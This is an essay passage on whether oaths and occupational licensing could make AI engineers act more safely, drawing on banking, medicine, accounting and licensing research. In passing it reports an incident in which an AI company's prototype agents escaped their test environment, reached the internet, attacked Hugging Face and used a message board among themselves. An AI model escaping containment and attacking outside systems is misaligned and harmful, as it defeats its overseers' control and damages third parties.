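Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20. Beforehand, 61 employees answered questions about their work and the other 67 about things like television. Those asked about things like television reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those asked about their work reported wins on 58.2%, which implies that they misreported about 16% of their losing tosses. Similar questions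 had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries or on 222 students.

Stöckl (2015) argues in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the bankers may have been doing what they thought their profession required, rather than abandoning a norm of honesty. Either reading gives some reason to doubt that a professional identity makes people careful.

*Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) describes a larger replication that did not find the effect. The 1,282 participants, including 768 bankers, came from the Middle East, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. But only two of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those two may have been unusually confident in their staff. The original result may hold for some banks and not others, and AI companies may not resemble either group.

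### The Dutch banker's oath

Cohn and his colleagues suggested that an oath could improve banking culture. The Netherlands had already begun requiring senior executives to take one in 2013, and it extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. Those who take the oath promise to work ethically and with care, to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, to make the customer's interests central, and to keep confidences. An outside body can reprimand or fine those who break the associated rules, or ban them from banking for a time.

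Every bank employee must take the oath, so researchers cannot easily compare sworn bankers with unsworn ones. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, instead tested the effect of reminding bankers of their oath. They sent trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 bank branches to ask about an €8,000 car loan. The "customers" had €12,000 in savings, enough to buy the car and keep a sensible reserve, so a loan would mainly have benefited the bank.

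Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer first asked what the banker's oath was for, the share fell to 29.9%. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, the share was 35.8%, not significantly different from the share without a reminder.

This is the best evidence that an oath can affect real professional decisions. It is weaker evidence that the oath itself matters, because the results for the two kinds of reminder differed by only four advisers, with 67 in each group. Advisers may also have feared that a customer who knew about the oath would complain. The people an AI model might harm are rarely present to remind its engineers of an oath; Hugging Face, for example, did not know that OpenAI was running the test.

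The oath's everyday effect looks modest. DutchNews.nl (2016) reported research in which two thirds of the financial staff who had taken the oath did not feel bound by it. *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024) found that the disciplinary system had contributed little to learning or correction. By the end of 2023 the system had received 1,296 reports and produced 214 rulings, 76 of them about staff copying customers' signatures. Snooping on customers' accounts was another common offence. Few cases concerned a bank's policies or products, and most of the accused were front-line staff.

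Half of the bank employees who answered the evaluators' survey either had not heard of the disciplinary system or did not know what it involved. Public trust in Dutch banks recovered from 26% in 2014 to 59% in 2024, but so much else changed in banking that the evaluators could not say how much the system had contributed.

Banks' own reports led to 95% of the complaints that reached the disciplinary tribunal. A similar system for AI would probably catch engineers who leaked documents more often than executives who rushed tests, because companies would have more reason to report the engineers.

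### What medicine has that AI lacks

A code or an oath may achieve little without other support. Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that medicine's principles depend on four supports that AI development lacked. Some of these have since grown stronger in AI development.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers, users and the people their systems affect may want different things. This is still true of engineers in 2026, although OpenAI's directors must now put its mission first on safety matters.

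Medicine also has a long history as a profession, and disasters have changed its rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. The Hugging Face break-in could become a similar turning point for AI. So far it has led to new rules at OpenAI and louder calls to make AI development a profession, but not to a shared code.

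Methods for turning principles into practice have changed the most since 2019. Mittelstadt objected that words like "fairness" were too vague to guide anyone. Large developers now have written risk frameworks, which SB 53 makes binding. But Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not prevent the company's agents from escaping their test environment.

Accountability has grown mainly for companies, through laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Individual developers still have no licence that can be revoked.

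Mittelstadt argued that ethics had to bind organisations as well as individuals. He thought codes for individuals direct attention to unethical people and away from unethical business models, even though employers constrain what developers can do. OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July supports him, because the leaders might have learned about the agents' message board through a rule about who must tell whom, but not through a promise to behave ethically. Mittelstadt also suggests licensing developers of high-risk AI, and does not treat binding organisations as an alternative to creating a profession.

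He argues from history and comparison, not experiments, so his evidence is not enough to determine which of the four supports matters most. He also accepts that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence.

### The Hinton Oath

*AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes an oath named after Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher who has warned that AI could escape human control. Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, drafted its nine promises and offers them as a starting point for people who know the field better.

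Some of the promises are very broad, such as using one's skills "to improve human life, not diminish it". Almost any engineer could make that promise sincerely without changing anything about her work. The promise resembles the appeals to character and trust that had little effect in Zickfeld's experiment. The promise to attribute the sources of training data is more useful, because a colleague could check whether the engineer had kept it.

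Engineers would also promise not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". This promise is closer to the main safety problem, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Read literally, it would forbid releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies, yet many engineers consider such releases beneficial. The promise would also have done little on 27 June if the on-call staff believed they had the agents under control.

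The experiments on honesty offer only limited support for promises like these. In the tax game, participants knew what they had earned and could tell the truth at once, and researchers could check their answers. An engineer who promises to do no harm often doesn't know whether her work will cause any. The harm may come years later, through other people's decisions, and a precaution against one danger may create another. She can break the promise without realising it, and researchers would struggle to measure whether the oath had worked.

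Even an oath that worked as well as the best one in the tax game might not stop unsafe work. Suppose it raised each engineer's chance of refusing such work from 69% to 81%, about as much as the oath in the game raised the share of people who reported honestly. If a company could ask ten engineers, each deciding independently, the chance that all ten refused would rise from about 2% to 12%.

An oath about honest reporting would fit the evidence better. Before a company restarted a test, everyone who had worked on it could declare in writing that they had reported every case they knew of where a model had reached the internet without permission. The declaration would name a specific act, come just before the decision to restart, and leave a record that investigators could check. At OpenAI, the leaders who restarted the tests in July might then have learned what one team saw in May, if the company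 had asked that team to sign.

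## How a licence for AI engineers would work

An engineer who ignores the ACM's code or breaks an oath can usually keep her job or find another one. If she needed a licence, a serious breach could end her career in AI, whichever company she worked for. Chinmayi Sharma has drawn up a plan for such a licence that is detailed enough to test.

### Sharma's plan

Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that professions tend to develop in the same order. Universities settle on a common curriculum, associations write codes of conduct, and eventually the law allows only licensed people to practise. Many universities already offer similar AI degrees, but very few require courses in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make such courses compulsory.

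Sharma wants engineers to prove their competence before they build commercial AI products, but she doesn't design an exam. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier version of her plan, lets the licensing body decide whether applicants need a degree, an exam or several years' experience, and whether licences should expire. In the 2025 version, this body is a federal board of engineers and lay members. American states license most professions, but Sharma thinks AI crosses borders too easily for state licensing to work.

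Researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence, because Sharma wants to regulate the practice of AI engineering and not the science. She points out that a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine either. The board would decide which tasks count as practice. Sharma says that training a model must count, but leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the model should. Over time the board could create several grades of licence, much as medicine now has nurse practitioners, who do work that only doctors used to do.

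The board and professional associations would write the rules. Sharma wants detailed technical guidance as well as ethical principles, and her model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, trying out drafts in the field and inviting public comment. She calls the ACM's code and the AI guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, "threadbare" by comparison.

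Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the rules. As in medicine, the board would investigate, hold hearings in some cases and allow appeals. It could revoke a licence, suspend it or restrict it to certain kinds of work. Milder penalties include fines, extra training, community service and a period of monitoring.

In a large team, it is often hard to tell who was at fault. Sharma proposes holding whoever gives a product final approval responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. She takes this idea from civil engineering. After a hotel walkway collapsed in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, a professional committee found that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for every part of it.

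Engineers would also benefit from licensing. An AI company could not order a licensed engineer to skip a required test, just as a hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if their care would suffer. An engineer who started her own company could also use her licence to reassure investors.

Sharma accepts that licensed professions sometimes protect themselves at the public's expense. Engineers might get the standards lowered, fail to enforce them or keep newcomers out. To stop the standards from being lowered, she would keep them out of statutes, where they go out of date, and prevent insurers from dictating them. To get them enforced, she would fund the board properly, open its disciplinary process to public view and perhaps hand enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. She would also split the board's seats equally between practising and non-practising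 members, and have the government use competition law against a board that shut people out unfairly.

These safeguards depend heavily on the government. Officials would appoint, fund and supervise the board, yet Sharma prefers a profession to ordinary regulation partly because she thinks officials lack expertise and give in too easily to the industry. Her position isn't quite contradictory, since supervising a board takes less expertise than writing rules for training models. But an administration that did not want to slow AI companies down could cripple the board just by underfunding it.

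In 2023 she wrote that legislators would have to act first, but by October 2026 she wanted engineers to build common norms first. She described to Gosier a self-governing association that would set standards, investigate complaints and protect its members. Without a licence to take away, the association would have little more power over engineers than the ACM has now. But if the law came first, the board could punish engineers but would have hardly any agreed rules to enforce.

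### Screening out bad work

One economic argument for licences is that customers often can't tell good work from bad. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how this can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as its main example.

The same thing could happen to a hospital buying AI tools. Suppose half the tools on sale are worth $100,000 to it and half are worthless, and it can't tell which are which. It will pay at most $50,000, the average value. If a good tool costs $60,000 to make, the makers of good tools will stop selling them, and only worthless tools will remain. A licence that kept out the makers of worthless tools would let the hospital pay up to $100,000, so the makers of good tools could stay in business.

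Hayne Leland developed the argument in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). In his model, a minimum standard helps most where customers value quality highly and it costs little to provide. It also harms customers who would have been happy to buy the cheap, low-quality services it removes. Leland found that a profession setting its own standard may well set it too high, which supports Sharma's wish for outsiders on the board.

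Sharma's example fits the theory well. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become, and hospitals used some of them. One review she cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use. The developers had made basic mistakes with their data and methods, which training and an exam might have prevented. But they had also finished some tools within four weeks, and even a well-qualified engineer can make mistakes when working that fast.

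Screening would do less at frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Google can judge an engineer's skill better than an exam could, and they already reject most applicants. The people most at risk also may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose OpenAI's engineers or buy the prototype that attacked it, so better information about the engineers' competence would not have helped it.

### The licence as a bond

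A licence can also make competent people more careful, because they could lose it. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) suggests deterring police officers and inspectors from taking bribes by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them a lot. The extra pay acts as a bond, a sum that someone forfeits for breaking the rules. Sharma (2023) makes the same point about engineers when she calls ignoring the standards "gambling with your own livelihood".

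The value of a licence, *V*, is how much more its holder expects to earn over the rest of her career with it than in her best job without it. If she has a chance *c* of losing it for misconduct, the threat deters her when *c* × *V* is greater than what she would gain from the misconduct. In a hypothetical case, a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $2 million would deter misconduct that would gain her less than $100,000.

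| Chance of losing the licence | Largest gain deterred, licence worth $500,000 | Licence worth $2 million | Licence worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 25% | $125,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $250,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

The $100,000 is small compared with pay at frontier AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Suppose an engineer with that much in shares could skip a test to get a release out on time, and the release would raise the share price by 5%. She would gain $75,000, so the threat would just about deter her. A colleague with $10 million in shares would gain $500,000, and deterring him would take a 25% chance of losing the licence.

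High pay also makes a licence worth more. An engineer who would earn $1 million a year less outside AI would lose $10 million over ten years, ignoring interest, if their licence were revoked. Even a 5% chance of that would deter misconduct that gains them up to $500,000. The threat is weakest for people who are already rich enough to retire. Executives often gain the most from releasing a model early, but the threat does not apply to them unless they also need a licence.

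Most engineers tempted to skip the test would probably be trying to keep their job rather than gain a windfall. If refusing to skip it would cost an engineer $300,000 in lost pay and unvested shares, a 5% chance of losing a $2 million licence wouldn't be enough to make her refuse. The chance would have to exceed 15%, though this threshold would be lower if her employer expected any replacement to refuse too.

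Better detection and reporting could make an engineer who breaks the rules much more likely to lose her licence. She loses it only if someone notices the breach, someone reports it, the board upholds the complaint, and the board then chooses revocation over a milder penalty. If those chances are 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance is 5%. If the company had to keep tamper-proof logs, so that someone noticed every breach, and staff with good legal protection reported 80% of them, the overall chance would rise to 20%. The same licence would then deter gains of up to $400,000. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside an AI company, so most reports would have to come from colleagues, and the licence's deterrent effect would depend on whistleblower laws.

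A licence gives an engineer more to lose, and so more reason to hide a mistake. Sharma wants AI engineers to share safety information as people in aviation do. American aviation regulators encourage such sharing partly by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI licensing board would probably need a similar rule.

A bond also deters people only from doing what they suspect is wrong, so it does little to prevent honest misjudgements, which may be what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Training could help more with those. Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) models a licence as a compulsory investment in skill. Skilled people find good work easier, so more of them think a reputation for it is worth keeping. In his model, customers who care a lot about quality benefit, while those who would have accepted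 lower quality have to pay more.

### Research, open models and foreign developers

Sharma's exemption for research creates a serious gap. The engineers who ran the prototype that attacked Hugging Face might not have needed a licence under her plan, because they were arguably doing research and because she leaves open whether testing counts as AI engineering. Medicine's distinction between practice and research doesn't transfer well to AI, because a drug in a laboratory can't do much to people outside, while an AI agent can if it reaches the internet. The board could close the gap by basing the licence requirement on what a system can do rather than on whether anyone intends to sell it.

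The exemption for open-source work causes a different problem. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, alter it and build products on it. An engineer who used one in a commercial product would need a licence, while the people who trained it might not. If she gave final approval to the product, she would be answering for training data she had never seen. She could refuse to approve any product built on such a model, which would amount to a ban, or approve it knowing little about that data.

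Sharma suggests that the profession might conclude that publishing very capable models is against the public interest, in which case Meta could not make its engineers do it. But such a rule would bind only licensed engineers, so if publishing models did not require a licence, Meta could give the job to someone without one.

The law could still reach a foreign company that sells its models in the country by requiring a locally licensed engineer to approve them, much as American states generally require one to seal the plans for a building, wherever the architect lives. The engineer would need access to the company's records to do this properly, and the company might prefer to leave the market. A model that people simply download has no seller to regulate. Sharma told Gosier that Chinese models are comparably powerful, and that the United States is unlikely to slow down without a multilateral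 agreement. A licence that slowed American companies would meet the same resistance.

### Doubts about feasibility

The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed an early draft of Sharma's article in a blog post, *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He saw the appeal of the idea, but wrote that "it never seemed feasible" and that he was not sure it had become so. He gave no detailed reasons, but his readers raised several objections. One thought that licensing works in fields that change slowly and agree on good practice, and that examiners in a fast-moving field would end up testing skills nobody uses any more. Others asked how anyone could control people who download models or build them in secret, and what a licence would achieve if other countries did not require one.

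In an interview with Fordham University, Sharma responded to the main objections she had heard to licensing. Some critics say AI is too young to have standards. She said it already has some, and that a profession can accept several schools of thought as long as each has scientific support. Others worry that licensing would harm innovation. She said research would remain unrestricted and that having fewer products on the market might not be a bad thing. She also expects engineers to come to support licensing, as she said American doctors did after a wave of lawsuits, having previously lobbied against it.

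Tolerating different schools of thought makes standards easier to agree on but harder to enforce. Respected AI researchers disagree about how dangerous current models are and which precautions are worth taking. An engineer accused of recklessness could often find a reputable expert who would have done the same, and the board could then punish only conduct that no reputable expert would defend.

Rapid change is a problem for any set of rules. Sharma reasonably argues that a profession can revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but the psychiatric manual she admires took six years. An AI manual that took as long would be out of date before it was published. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist six years before the Hugging Face break-in.

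Her 2023 essay suggests a more realistic start, with crude minimum standards that rule out only the worst practices. Some safety rules also go out of date slowly because they don't depend on how a model works. For example, if agents have reached the internet without permission during a test, nobody should restart the test until someone has found out how and told everyone responsible for it. That rule would have made sense in 2020 and would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026. The board could put rules like this in the licence and leave the latest testing methods to guidance that it updates every few months.

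### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, but Sharma's plan assumes that people build AI systems. An exam in programming would test skills that engineers use less and less, and a ban on unlicensed work would make little sense if it applied to the agents.

Licensing the people who supervise AI agents would make them answerable for work they might not have time to check. Doctors and lawyers already answer for unlicensed assistants, but agents work far faster than assistants do. If an engineer supervised agents that made 1,000 changes to a program in an eight-hour day, she would have less than half a minute to look at each one. If one of those changes caused an accident, the licensing board would have to either punish her for something she could not realistically have found or let her off and leave nobody accountable.

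It would be fairer to judge the engineer on the decisions she had time to make, such as which systems the agents may reach, what tests their work must pass, what should trigger an alarm and who can shut them down. Her licence would resemble a permit to run a hazardous plant more than a programming qualification. It would also fit the Hugging Face case better, because the failures there had more to do with access and alarms than with anyone's code.

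Automation also weakens the licence because fewer people can refuse when a company needs only a few to supervise and approve its agents' work. Before the *Challenger* launch, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol refused to sign the launch recommendation, and one manager's signature was enough to replace his. The law could make it harder to bypass a refusal this way by requiring companies to name the responsible engineer before a test begins and to tell the board if they replace her.

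The bond also shrinks if engineers expect the AI they build to take their jobs soon, because they have fewer years of licensed income to lose. A licence that brings in an extra $400,000 a year is worth $2 million to someone who expects five more years of such work, but only $800,000 to someone who expects two. If being careless carries a 5% chance of revocation, the threat of losing the licence deters the first engineer from carelessness that would gain them up to $100,000, but the second only up to $40,000.

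### What legislatures have proposed

No legislature appears to have adopted a licence like Sharma's, and the bills that come closest mostly license companies or systems. For example, a New York State Assembly bill, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), would require a licence for operators, meaning whoever distributes a high-risk AI system and controls its development. An operator could be an individual but would usually be a company. The bill would not require engineers to pass an exam or complete any training.

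The state's secretary of state could refuse a licence if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant or its associates did not inspire confidence. Each operator would need an ethics board of at least five people, none of them its officers or directors, to report every year on all the ways people might use the system. The operator would also have to keep logs for ten years and be able to shut the system down. The main weakness of threatening to revoke a licence is that misconduct is hard to detect, and the logs would make detection easier.

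Individual employees who deliberately released a high-risk system's source code so widely that nobody could contain it would commit a felony, and those who did so negligently would commit a misdemeanour. The secretary of state could also refuse future licences to people who had worked on a system that its creators knowingly failed to register. This would be much milder than striking off a doctor, because they could still work as engineers for a licensed company.

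The bill's code of ethics binds everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, but its principles are the broad kind that Sharma wants to go beyond, such as that AI systems should be "robust, secure, and reliable". Except for autonomous weapons, the licence covers only systems already in use, so OpenAI's internal prototype would probably have fallen outside it.

For publicly available code, the bill treats the platform that hosts a system as its operator. This gives the state someone to regulate, but it could make a platform such as Hugging Face legally responsible for many high-risk models that other people built.

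LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists a 2023 version of the bill as dead, and LegiList's *A 3356* shows the current version in committee, with its latest action in January 2026.

Another bill, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2025) that November, would rely on existing professions instead of creating a new one. Anyone developing AI for a field such as medicine, law or engineering would have to involve at least one licensed or otherwise credentialled expert from that field in designing, training, testing and monitoring it. The expert would need three years' experience, and a developer who broke the rules could pay up to $50,000 per violation. Having a doctor on the team might make a bad medical tool easier to spot, but the bill would not let her veto the tool's release. The bill also would not help with general-purpose models or hacking tests, which don't belong to any of these professions.

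Several African countries have considered licences too. A Nigerian bill that had its first reading in 2023 would require people and organisations to register with a national AI council and get its approval before deploying an AI system, including one built abroad, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025). The council could withdraw this permission to operate, but the process does not test anyone's competence.

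Ghana's draft is closer to a personal licence. *Invitation for Comments*, from the country's information technology agency, NITA, describes compulsory licences for technology service providers and penalties for false certification. MyJoyOnline reports that technology professionals would also need certification. If they could not work without it, the certification would in effect be a licence, though for all of computing rather than AI in particular. Technology analyst Barnabas Nii Laryea told the outlet that the draft would create barriers for young innovators.

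Kenya came closest to considering a profession specifically for AI. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya, a private association, sent the National Assembly a draft bill to create a governing body like the one for the country's lawyers (Kiprono, 2024, *Kenya's AI regulatory model must consider global trends, human rights*). TechCabal's *Kenya's AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) reported that unlicensed AI businesses would face fines or up to two years in prison. The society's copy of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* does not require a licence. It offers every Kenyan free membership and provides for a code of conduct. This copy mentions a draft law from 2025, so the society must have edited it after submitting the bill and may have removed the licence requirement.

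The draft has made no progress, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*. Kenya's Senate has since taken up a different bill, the Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), which classifies AI systems by risk and does not license the people who build them. It does set qualifications for the new AI commissioner, who would need a master's degree and at least ten years' experience in a relevant field.

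## What occupational licensing has done to quality, prices and discipline

Nobody has yet licensed AI engineers in the way Sharma proposes, so the best evidence on what a licence does comes from other occupations, and the United States has plenty of it. In the early 1950s about 5% of American workers needed a licence, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reports that about one in five employed adults now holds one. States license different occupations and began at different dates, so researchers can compare them.

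### Why the effect is hard to measure

If fewer mothers die in states that license midwives, licensing may be the reason, but those states may also be richer or have cleaner water. Researchers therefore compare how death rates change when a state introduces a licence with how they change over the same period in states that do not. If deaths fell, for example, from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in the state with the new licence and from 700 to 650 in the others, researchers would attribute the additional drop of 50 to the licence. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deaths would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups. Nobody can prove that, but researchers can check whether death rates in the two groups followed the same trend before the law changed.

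Quality is also hard to observe. A hospital patient's recovery depends on many specialists, so the effect of changing the rules for one of them is hard to detect. Many studies measure pay instead, but doctors' pay could rise after licensing because they are better or because they have fewer competitors. Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, point out that economists have often treated higher pay and fewer entrants as signs of a profession protecting itself, although a licence that worked as intended could have the same effects. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence about the work itself.

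### Midwives and doctors in the early twentieth century

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that a licence can save lives. It covers American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states required midwives to hold a licence. Before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife. Most women then gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife, so the link between the attendant's skill and the mother's survival was unusually direct.

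Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, when about 650 mothers died per 100,000 births. If midwives attended 40% of births, as one historical estimate suggests for the years before the First World War, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18%.

Anderson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in states about to pass a law. Licensing had no visible effect on deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which should also have fallen if better general hygiene had saved the mothers. Using city records and allowing for each city's own trend, the researchers got a similar estimate of 6.7%.

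Even an undemanding licence seems to have helped. In eight of the states, a midwife could qualify after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and deaths there fell by about 5%. The estimated fall was larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but that difference could be due to chance. An official in South Carolina wrote in 1920 that the teaching "consists principally of what not to do". Midwives learned to keep their hands clean, not to use forceps and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that attendants often spread, fell by about 8%.

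The results for doctors are more mixed. According to Law and Kim, 20 states had licensed doctors by 1880 and all 48 had by 1900. The early laws were often weak. Illinois, for instance, let people without a medical degree qualify by examination, though its board of health still estimated that the law had driven at least 1,400 of them out of the state within a year. States then added requirements such as a four-year medical degree, two years of prior college and an internship.

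Law and Kim counted how many of seven such requirements each state had and compared the count with death rates between 1900 and 1930. States with stricter rules had fewer deaths from appendicitis and childbirth, and fewer infant deaths. Cancer deaths did not change, which makes sense because even the best doctors could do little about cancer. Appendicitis is the most convincing case, since it strikes more or less at random and surgeons had recently learned to operate on it safely.

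Diabetes fits less well, because stricter licensing made no measurable difference to deaths from it even though doctors could treat it with insulin from 1922. The estimated fall in maternal deaths also looks too large. Each extra requirement was associated with about one fewer maternal death per 1,000 births, or roughly 15% of the rate at the time. Anderson and colleagues note that this estimate uses only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed between them could explain it.

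The effect of licensing depends on the conditions in which it is introduced, as a more recent change in midwifery shows. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing in 1910 restricted an open trade, but these later licences gave mothers more choice of attendant when hospitals were already close by and most midwives were trained.

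### Accountants, teachers and home repairs

American accountants offer a good test of whether more training produces better professionals. Candidates for certified public accountant (CPA) once needed 120 semester hours of college, usually four years' worth, and had to pass an exam. Starting in 1983, states raised the requirement to 150 hours, in effect adding a fifth year. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) used the fact that states made the change at different times to study the effect of the extra year.

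The rule cut the number of first-time exam candidates by 15%. It deterred a range of candidates, including strong ones of the kind who passed all four parts at the first sitting. Barrios also used online résumés to follow the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs. Those who had trained under the new rule were promoted no faster than the others, stayed no longer in public accounting and wrote no better.

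Résumés measure skill indirectly, and Barrios warns that the rule may have brought improvements he could not see. But they do reflect some differences, since CPAs with master's degrees were promoted faster. The result was probably disappointing in part because states let candidates fill the extra hours with almost anything, including courses unrelated to accounting. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, reports that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates, probably because their families had less money to pay for the extra year. At least half the states are now creating routes that replace some of the extra college with work experience, according to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*.

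Barrios compared a tougher licence with an existing one, whereas the midwife study compared a licence with none. We can therefore infer little from his results about what would happen if anyone could audit a public company.

Research on teachers shows a similar pattern. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan, in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008), found that compulsory tests raised new teachers' pay but did not attract people from more selective colleges. Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2020) also used college selectivity as a rough measure of quality, and found that stricter requirements did raise the bottom of the range among secondary school teachers. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger (2008) used pupils' test scores in New York City and found that certified and uncertified teachers differed little on average, while teachers with the same certification differed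 a great deal. A school would have learned more about how good its teachers were by watching them for a year or two than by checking their certificates.

Customers can sometimes do that sort of checking themselves. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examined transactions on a large website for hiring home-improvement tradespeople. Customers responded more to reviews than to whether the website had verified a licence. Places with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied. However, a customer can judge a paint job much more easily than the wiring behind it, and satisfaction would not reflect a danger that nobody had noticed.

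Anderson and colleagues summarise other studies, which had mixed results. Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth than other recruits, and basic dental work cost more in those states. Stricter rules for child care reduced the number of centres but improved the quality of care.

### What licensing costs workers and customers

Kleiner and Soltas tried to add up the gains and losses from licensing across many occupations. They looked at jobs that only some states license, such as electricians, opticians and dental assistants, and estimated the effect of a state moving from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody.

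| Outcome | Estimated effect of licensing |
|---|---|
| Hourly wages | +15% |
| Hours per worker | +3% |
| Number of people in the occupation | −29% |
| Total benefit to workers and customers | −12% |

If workers and customers together gain $100 million from trading a service, requiring a licence reduces that gain to about $88 million. Workers bear 70% of the loss. Their higher wages cover only about 60% of the time and money they spend on compulsory training. Customers seem to get something for the higher prices, because they are willing to pay more for licensed work, which makes up for about 80% of the increase.

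The result applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas are clear that it is not direct evidence about doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. They do find that customers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating that trend suggests that licensing is worth having in the occupations every state licenses, but there is no state without licensed doctors to check this against.

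For AI, the more serious limitation is that the calculation counts benefits only to workers and paying customers. Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody else is affected, but note that this may be wrong in construction, where a badly built wall can fall on a passer-by. Hugging Face was in the passer-by's position. A licence that looked wasteful in the calculation could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm to third parties.

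The 29% fall in employment would also be judged differently in AI, where people who want frontier development to slow down might welcome fewer engineers, and Sharma is not troubled by the prospect of fewer AI products. But a licence that covered testing and security would shrink safety teams too, unless those jobs were easier to enter.

### How often medical boards punish doctors

Medicine is a useful test of how likely professionals are to lose a licence, because its boards have more than a century of experience.

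The consumer group Public Citizen ranks state medical boards by how often they take serious action against doctors, most recently in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. Ohio's board ranked highest, with 1.82 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors it licensed, and Indiana's ranked lowest, with 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors*. At those rates, a typical doctor would have about a 7% chance of a serious sanction over a 40-year career in Ohio and about a 0.7% chance in Indiana.

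Robert Oshel, who co-wrote an earlier edition of the ranking, sees no evidence that doctors are worse in some states than in others. He told The Hospitalist that the differences come from how boards enforce the law, doctors' dominance of the boards and inadequate budgets. Other factors may explain some of the gap. For example, a board may license many doctors who practise mainly in another state, and have little reason to discipline them. But such factors seem unlikely to produce a tenfold difference.

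Nobody knows how many doctors deserve a sanction, so these rates do not give the chance that a bad doctor will face one. The table shows what that chance would be under three guesses of how many deserve one.

| Doctors who deserve a serious sanction each year | Chance of receiving one in Ohio | In Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 9% | 0.9% |

On the middle row's figures, if a licence were worth $2 million to its holder and every serious sanction ended a career, the threat would deter misconduct worth up to about $360,000 in Ohio and $34,000 in Indiana. The real figures would be lower, because serious sanctions often include probation and restrictions that let a doctor keep working. Doctors with identical licences can therefore face very different incentives, depending on how actively their boards discipline misconduct.

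Boards may also have become less strict. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* gives a national rate of 3.05 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in 2009, down from a peak of 3.72 in 2004. The 2009 rate is well above even Ohio's recent rate. However, the older figures came from the Federation of State Medical Boards, and actions may have been counted differently, which could explain at least part of the apparent fall since then.

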